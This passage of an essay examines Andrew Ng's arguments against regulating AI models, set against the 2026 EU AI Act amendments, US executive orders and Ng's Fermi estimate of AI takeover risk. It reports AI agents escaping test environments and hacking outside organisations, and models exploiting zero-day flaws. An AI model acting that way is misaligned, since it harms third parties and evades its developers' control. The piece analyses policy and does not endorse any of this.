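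One of the open letters that Marcus quotes says that only the developers know a model's training data, the design of its safeguards and its likely vulnerabilities. A flaw in one model can also reach thousands of applications, so it is cheaper to fix at the source. The Future of Life Institute adds that the European Digital SME Alliance raised the problem on behalf of 45,000 enterprises. Many small companies buy models and would benefit from duties on the sellers, which complicates Ng's view of model regulation as a burden on small companies.

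Ng could reply that buyers can protect themselves by demanding information in their contracts or switching to another model. Open-weight models support this argument, since a buyer can test them freely and retrain them to some extent. But weights alone don't reveal what a developer trained the model on, and a small firm has little bargaining power over a company the size of Google. The model duties also don't replace rules for applications, so the hiring firm would still have to check how its own tool treats applicants.

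Ng's other comparison is about misuse. In his July 2025 letter, *How The U.S. “One Big Beautiful Bill” Will Shape AI Regulation*, he likened California's vetoed bill SB 1047 to making a hammer's manufacturer liable for what someone does with it. Others had used the same comparison to argue against the AI Act in 2023. The Future of Life Institute rejected it at the time, likening it to the slogan that people, not guns, kill people. It replied that restricting the development and distribution of a technology can reduce the harm even when the technology falls into the wrong hands.

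The gun comparison has its own weakness, because many guns are made to injure and general-purpose models are not. A better answer to Ng's hammer comparison is that a hammer's buyer can see what it does, and its maker is still responsible if the head flies off. His comparison is a good argument against punishing developers for every crime their users commit, but not against asking them to find defects that only they can find, which is closer to what the AI Act does.

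### What the EU loosened

By May 2025, The Batch was reporting a retreat from the Act. *EU Loosens AI Regulations* covered an announcement by Henna Virkkunen, the EU's head of digital policy, that the EU would ease its rules and withdraw a provision letting citizens sue AI companies for damages. The Batch commented that the EU had "overreached" but that the Act was flexible enough to let it pull back. The provision on damages belonged to a separate proposal, the AI Liability Directive, and not to the AI Act, as The Batch's 2026 story makes clear.

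Ng went further in his July 2025 letter, writing that many regulators had realised that many of the Act's "protections" were not helpful, and had relaxed some of its provisions. The claim that they had already relaxed provisions was premature. The EU had promised changes but had not yet amended the Act, and the Commission proposed its amendments only that November, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026).

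Negotiators agreed on those amendments on 7 May 2026, and they took effect on 27 July. They did the following to the parts of the Act that matter most for Ng's argument:

| Part of the Act | Earlier view | Change in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk applications | Ng, 2023: the draft "thoughtfully addresses" several | Main duties postponed to December 2027, or August 2028 for AI in regulated products |
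| General-purpose models | Ng, 2023: reporting duties "onerous"; Batch comment, 2025: systemic risk "misguided" | No delay; wider supervisory powers for the AI Office |
| Sexual deepfakes made without consent | Ng, 2025: an application worth banning | New ban from 2 December 2026 |

Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* (2026) states that the amendments did not suspend or defer the duties on general-purpose models. They made one small procedural change, removing the Commission's power to give a code of practice general legal force. Developers can still rely on a code that the authorities judge adequate. The AI Office also gained exclusive supervision of most applications made by the developer of the underlying model, and of AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines. The previous summer, 44 chief executives had unsuccessfully asked for a two-year delay to the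 model rules.

The official reasons for the delay only partly support Ng's criticism. The preamble to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) attributes the delay to late technical standards and unprepared national authorities, which had made compliance more burdensome than expected, and states that the level of protection should not fall. The problem was mostly that companies had no settled way to comply. Ng's criticism applies better to a smaller duty, which required companies to ensure that their staff understood AI. The EU softened it after concluding that strict obligations would not suit every company. Lobbying and fear of falling behind the United States and China also played a part, as Wharton describes, and a preamble is unlikely to discuss those at length.

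The new ban on sexual deepfakes is the kind of regulation Ng wants, and the preamble says the ban should not stop companies from developing the technical ability to generate images. But the preamble also lists cleaning the training data and training a model to refuse requests among the possible safeguards, so even a rule about one application can influence how developers train models.

In its comment in *Europe Pauses Some AI Regulations*, written after the May agreement, The Batch called the amendments "a good step for European competitiveness" that kept the Act's helpful elements. This is hard to reconcile with its July 2025 comment, in which it wanted relief for model developers and more attention to applications, because the EU mostly did the reverse. The two comments don't strictly contradict each other, since one can support rules for applications and still want to wait for workable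 standards. But in the later comment The Batch didn't object to the EU keeping the duties on models, which suggests that it was at least as interested in lighter regulation generally as in the distinction between models and applications. Ng didn't sign either comment. He is more consistent about that distinction in his own letters, though in his July 2025 letter he welcomed the loosening of the Act without distinguishing its rules for applications from its rules for models.

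### Enforcement in late 2026

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to model developers on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its enforcement powers began. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents such developers, reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that those with systemic-risk models received extra questions about their additional duties. He also says the Office had been very cooperative until then.

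The first hard case involves OpenAI and Anthropic, two American companies whose AI agents got out of test environments during the summer and hacked outside organisations, among them the model-hosting platform Hugging Face. The Commission sent both companies questions in October. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission later also asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed in response. On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations, which could open that month or in January. The Commission said only that it was assessing the replies, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026).

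The Office has limited resources for this work. Soares reports that it had 145 staff in July, including 34 in its regulation and compliance team and 38 in its AI safety team. An open letter to EU leaders, summarised by Uuk, complains that the heaviest duties depend on what companies declare about themselves, and asks the EU to build the capacity to check their compute use and test results. So far, developers of the most capable models have faced detailed questions and the threat of an investigation, a lighter burden than the stifling one Ng feared.

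It is also uncertain whether the Act covers the summer's two incidents, because it exempts research and both happened during testing. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research, but legal experts have questioned that reading. A law confined to applications would be even harder to apply to such a case, because the harm came from tests inside the companies, not from misuse of a product.

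## Were the risks hypothetical? The revocation and the 2026 order

### What ended in January 2025

President Trump revoked the 2023 order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Three days later he signed a replacement that gave his advisers 180 days to write an AI Action Plan and told agencies to review what they had done under the old order.

The Batch welcomed the revocation in *White House Orders Muscular AI Policy* (2025), which described the 2023 order as aimed at "hypothetical, rather than actual, AI risks" and training compute as "a poorly thought-out proxy" for risk. The article conceded that the AI Safety Institute, which the Biden administration had created inside the Commerce Department to work with developers on testing, had hampered progress less than some people had feared. The Batch had been more favorable to the order in November 2023.

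Ng didn't sign that comment. In a February 2025 letter, *The Difference Between “AI Safety” and “Responsible AI”*, he responded to a speech by Vice President Vance in Paris, writing that he was "thrilled to see the U.S. government focus on opportunities in AI". The letter does not mention the revocation.

By January 2025 agencies had done most of what the order required. The Council on Foreign Relations, in *What to Know About the New Trump Administration Executive Order* (2025), calls the tasks "essentially completed" and concludes that the repeal itself had little substantive effect. A trade-association official interviewed by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, said that finished guidance and reports would probably stay in place unless agencies replaced them. But the revocation greatly changed the part of the order that Ng objected to, because it halted proposed rules and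 the requirement that companies give the government their safety-test results.

### Two meanings of "hypothetical"

A hypothetical harm can be one that hasn't happened yet or one that probably never will. Only the second kind is safe to ignore, since the point of asking for reports is to learn about a danger before it does damage.

Events since 2023 bear on all three dangers that the order named (weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control). The evidence on cyberattacks is the strongest, and Ng came to accept it. The evidence on loss of control is the hack by OpenAI's agents in July 2026. On weapons, Barrett (2026), in *Making Sense of AI Dread?*, cites a report that Anthropic published that September about criminals and state-sponsored groups using its models to design bombs and deadly pathogens. That report is evidence that people try to do this, but it doesn't establish that the models gave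 them anything they couldn't have found elsewhere.

In his 2023 Senate statement, Ng compared asking a chatbot how to make a biological weapon with asking it how to win an Olympic medal. The advice may be sensible, but the hard part comes afterward, which for a weapon means the laboratory work and the many steps needed to make and spread the organism. Most of the biologists he had consulted seemed to agree. He also expected an early warning, because well-funded drug companies would be producing cheap new cures before a poorly funded terrorist could make a capable pathogen.

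The Olympic comparison is reasonable, though it gets weaker if models also become good at troubleshooting laboratory work. The early warning is less reliable, because cures might not arrive before weapons. Companies spend years in trials proving that a new drug is safe and effective, which isn't required for a weapon.

### One in ten million

The Senate statement also contains Ng's only worked calculation of a catastrophic risk. He wanted to replace vague fear with a Fermi estimate, a rough calculation that breaks an event into steps, assigns each a probability and multiplies them. His example was the chance that AI takes over and causes human extinction within 100 years:

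1. One of the world's top AI systems goes rogue and adopts a goal that involves wiping out humanity, perhaps as a way to cut carbon emissions. He put this below 0.1%, because advanced systems already know that people want them to obey the law and avoid harm.
2. The other leading AI systems fail to notice and stop it. He put this below 1%.
3. The rogue system gains the means to kill everyone, for example by getting hold of nuclear weapons or manipulating the people who control them. He put this below 1% too.

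0.1% × 1% × 1% = 1/1,000 × 1/100 × 1/100 = 1 in 10,000,000

He added that, at that rate, this cause would be expected to wipe out humanity about once in a billion years. He called the calculation hypothetical, admitted that its assumptions were debatable, and asked for a more rigorous study. But he wrote that he believed the risk was "vanishingly small" regardless.

The method is good because it lets people see exactly where they disagree. Whether it gives a useful number depends on the inputs, which are Ng's own guesses.

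The second and third steps may depend on the first. Leading developers use similar methods and data, so a fault that makes one system go rogue may well be present in its rivals, which would then be poor safeguards. A system that nobody stops also has more time to gain dangerous abilities. Multiplying the three figures is still correct if each one already takes the earlier steps into account, as Ng's wording suggests he intended. However, none of his reasons for choosing 1% deals with shared faults. If each figure instead ignores the earlier steps, the three figures don't determine the combined probability. It could be as high as 0.1%, ten thousand times his result, if the second and third events always accompanied the first.

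The table shows how much the product moves. Apart from Ng's, the inputs are illustrations and nobody's considered estimate.

| Assumption | System goes rogue | Others fail to stop it | It gains the means | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ng's inputs | 0.1% | 1% | 1% | 1 in 10 million |
| Every input ten times lower | 0.01% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 1 in 10 billion |
| Every input ten times higher | 1% | 10% | 10% | 1 in 10,000 |
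| Other systems share the fault | 0.1% | 50% | 10% | 1 in 20,000 |
| A pessimist's inputs | 20% | 50% | 50% | 1 in 20 |

Uncertainty about the inputs also raises the estimate. Suppose someone is 90% confident in Ng's figures and gives a 10% chance to figures that are each ten times higher. Their overall estimate is then about 1 in 100,000, a hundred times Ng's, and nearly all of it comes from the higher figures.

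Another problem with his first figure is that it has to cover every leading system built in a century, while his reason for it concerns the systems of 2023. If 0.1% were the chance in a single year, the chance over a hundred years would be about 9.5%. The July 2026 hack was very far from a plan to wipe out humanity, but it also weakens his reason, since OpenAI's agents broke into a company's computers regardless of what they knew about the law.

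Finally, the calculation covers only one path, and including others can only raise the total. It leaves out several systems acting together, people using AI to kill on purpose, and a gradual loss of human control that stops short of extinction.

Ng's estimate of a one in ten million chance that AI kills everyone is far below the estimates of many of his colleagues. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at major AI conferences. Over half gave at least a 10% chance to human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity, which is a million times Ng's figure, though the survey question was broader because it included disempowerment. In 2023 Ng objected to averaging people's opinions because, he argued, people overestimate vivid and improbable disasters. That is a fair warning about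 surveys, but it doesn't make his own guess any more accurate. He was right that nobody can prove AI will never kill everyone, but an estimate as low as his still needs evidence.

### Who gains from fear

Ng also dismisses extreme risks by asking who benefits from the warnings. In the Senate statement, he says large companies want licensing and reporting rules that would "pull up the ladder" behind them, especially against open-source competitors. He argues that non-profits "create phantoms" so they can raise money to fight them, and that individuals gain visibility and speaking fees. In *The Psychology of AI Doom*, a letter that a blog reposted in December 2025, he added that some entrepreneurs talk up the danger to attract investors, since a technology that could destroy the world must be worth a lot.

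Ng has always accepted that some people sincerely fear extinction from AI. In a signed letter of March 2026, *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public*, he wrote that he respects them, even though he deeply disagrees. The letter criticised organisations that survey the public to find whichever message will turn it against AI, and supported a federal law to override state limits on AI development. By September 2026 he was harsher. Constantin (2026), in *Andrew Ng calls the AI extinction warnings science fiction*, reports that he told Bloomberg TV the industry was again stoking fears of catastrophe for publicity and to shape regulation. An Anthropic researcher had just resigned with a public warning that reached 150 million views. Constantin's outlet had looked into the wave of posts that followed and found that they were imitative rather than coordinated.

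A person's motive can be a reason to trust their word less when there is no other evidence, but it can't show that their claim is false. Ng's argument is therefore strongest against unsupported claims by chief executives, and weak against test results that outsiders can repeat.

Anyone making this argument also has to explain warnings from people who don't stand to gain. Alexander points out that most of the researchers in the 2024 survey were academics with no company affiliation, and that the heads of the AI companies gave the same warnings before they had companies. A September 2026 article in Fortune describes an open letter from July in which more than 1,100 employees of frontier AI companies, including Anthropic co-founders and OpenAI's chief scientist, asked the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development. Asking the government to help slow down their own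 employers is an unlikely way for them to make money, although a slower race could benefit whichever company is ahead.

Large companies also don't all want the same rules. In May 2026 the White House was preparing the executive order on AI and cybersecurity that President Trump signed on 2 June (hereafter the 2026 order). SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that Elon Musk, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and the venture capitalist David Sacks opposed the draft, while Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI supported its system for vetting models. This split fits Ng's theory in one respect, because the two supporters keep their best models closed and Meta has given many of its models away. But the vetting was voluntary, so it would have been a poor way to shut out competitors.

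Warning about danger can also hurt a company's business. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using two new Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and the company suspended both for all users a day later, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). If Anthropic had called its models dangerous to gain a commercial advantage, the plan backfired badly. Ng has a stronger example from the same month. In a signed letter, he objected that Anthropic had restricted the use of Fable 5 for building competing models and had defended this on safety grounds. A company that limits its competitors in the name of safety deserves the suspicion he recommends.

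Ng has interests too. DeepLearning.AI makes some of its courses with companies that build models, such as the Google course that The Batch (2026) advertised on 22 May. He also founded AI Fund, which starts and invests in AI companies, and such start-ups benefit from cheap models and light regulation. Amazon appointed him to its board in April 2024, but it is also a major investor in Anthropic, so that tie could favour either side. Interests like these are a reason to check Ng's claims and Anthropic's warnings, but not to reject either.

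### Cybersecurity before and after Mythos

On cybersecurity, Ng has changed his emphasis more than his theory. In 2023 he argued that if AI makes flaws in software easier to find, "the advantage lies with the defender", who can fix them. His example was open-source software, where anyone can look for flaws and developers patch them quickly. He made one exception, for attackers with much greater resources than their victims, such as a hostile state using advanced AI against a regional bank that has nothing comparable. He recommended investing in AI-assisted defence and having the government spread good security practice.

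Anthropic announced its Mythos model in April 2026. The company said Mythos could find and exploit zero-day vulnerabilities, which are flaws unknown to the software's makers, in every major operating system and web browser. The Batch reported in its 22 May issue that Google's researchers had found hackers using a language model to discover an unknown flaw in a popular web administration tool, and believed they had stopped a large attack. The UK's AI Security Institute found that Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could reliably carry out attacks that would take a person three hours, up from the one hour it had forecast. A security firm also used Mythos to get through Apple's defences and took its method to Apple, which began work on a patch. The Batch called the model a clear advance for both threats and defences.

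In *AI Regulations Must Balance Innovation and Risk* (2026), his signed letter on the 2026 order, Ng still expected better detection of flaws to favour defenders, but now only "eventually". Until then, attackers could exploit flaws that defenders had not had the resources to find and patch. He called this "a legitimate risk" and wanted governments to shorten the period.

The delay matters because once a flaw is found, someone still has to write and test a patch, and every organisation that uses the software has to install it. An attacker needs only one organisation that hasn't installed it. AI can help attackers and defenders find flaws faster without making a small hospital install its updates any sooner. As long as patching remains slower than discovery, the situation Ng treated as an exception in 2023 could therefore apply to a large share of ordinary organisations.

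### The 2026 order

The White House first considered a much stricter policy. In Bloomberg's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026), the president's economic adviser Kevin Hassett describes a process in which developers would release models only after they had "been proven safe, just like an FDA drug". The May draft was already voluntary, but it would have given the government access to models 90 days before release. President Trump postponed the signing after Sacks and others objected. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) credits Sacks with cutting the period to 30 days and resisting officials who wanted to make early access compulsory.

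Section 3 of the order, which the White House published as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies 60 days to do two things. They had to develop a classified test of models' cyber capabilities, which the director of the National Security Agency would use to decide which ones count as "covered frontier models". They also had to design a voluntary framework in which developers could:

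- ask the government whether a model under development is a covered one;
- give the government access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners;
- choose with the government which partners get it early.

Under section 3(c), nothing in the section authorises a compulsory licence or advance approval for new models. Other parts of the order set up a clearinghouse to coordinate the discovery and patching of flaws, help organisations such as rural hospitals and community banks get security tools, and direct prosecutors to prioritise crimes in which people use AI to break into computers. The help for community banks is close to what Ng asked for in 2023, when he used a regional bank as his example.

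The 2026 order offers the government more than the reports that the 2023 order required, because officials can examine the model itself, but only if the developer agrees. The new order may not change much in practice. *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic had already agreed to let the Commerce Department test their models before release.

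### Whether Ng's rule survived

Ng called the order "a reasonable compromise" but also "a close call", and thanked Sacks for making it reasonable. He described the voluntary sharing of models as helpful.

Ng's approval of the 2026 framework is consistent with his rule against regulating the technology, if regulation means compulsion. Participation is voluntary, and the order's criminal provisions deal with what people do with AI, as he prefers. His approval is harder to reconcile with the reasoning behind the rule, that a model's risks become clear only in an application. Under the framework, officials examine models before release to see what they can do, and Ng approved of it because of a danger that one model had revealed. He had therefore accepted that a model's abilities can concern the government before anyone builds a product with it. His remaining objection was to compulsory and burdensome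 rules.

A voluntary scheme may not resolve even that objection. The law firm Ropes & Gray warns that voluntary frameworks with broad participation tend to become standards that everyone has to meet, and that companies that stay out may face informal pressure. Because the test is classified, a developer may not know in advance whether its model is covered. Ng's 2023 prediction that reporting duties would grow heavier applies equally to the framework he welcomed.

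Ng worried about what lobbyists would do with a risk that was now real, and he used hair braiding as an example. A braider with poor hygiene could give a client lice or an infection. Many US states respond by requiring hundreds of hours of training for a licence, which keeps small businesses out of the trade. Ng would rather have no regulation of braiding than that much. He wrote, "Often, no regulation will be better than over-regulation," and concluded that governments unsure of finding the right balance in AI should slow down.

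Hair braiding is an easy case because the worst outcome is small and affects one client at a time, and regulators can correct a mistake later. A cyberattack on a hospital network has none of these features, and Ng had just called the cyber risk legitimate. The comparison supports the narrower point that officials facing a real danger may choose a remedy that does more harm than the danger itself.

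Ng soon had a better example, when the Commerce Department restricted Mythos 5 and Fable 5 ten days after the president signed the order. The department lifted the restrictions less than three weeks later. Ng opposed them in the same signed letter in which he criticised Anthropic. The ban on licensing in section 3(c) did not prevent the restrictions, because it limits only what that section authorises and the department had used its separate power over exports.
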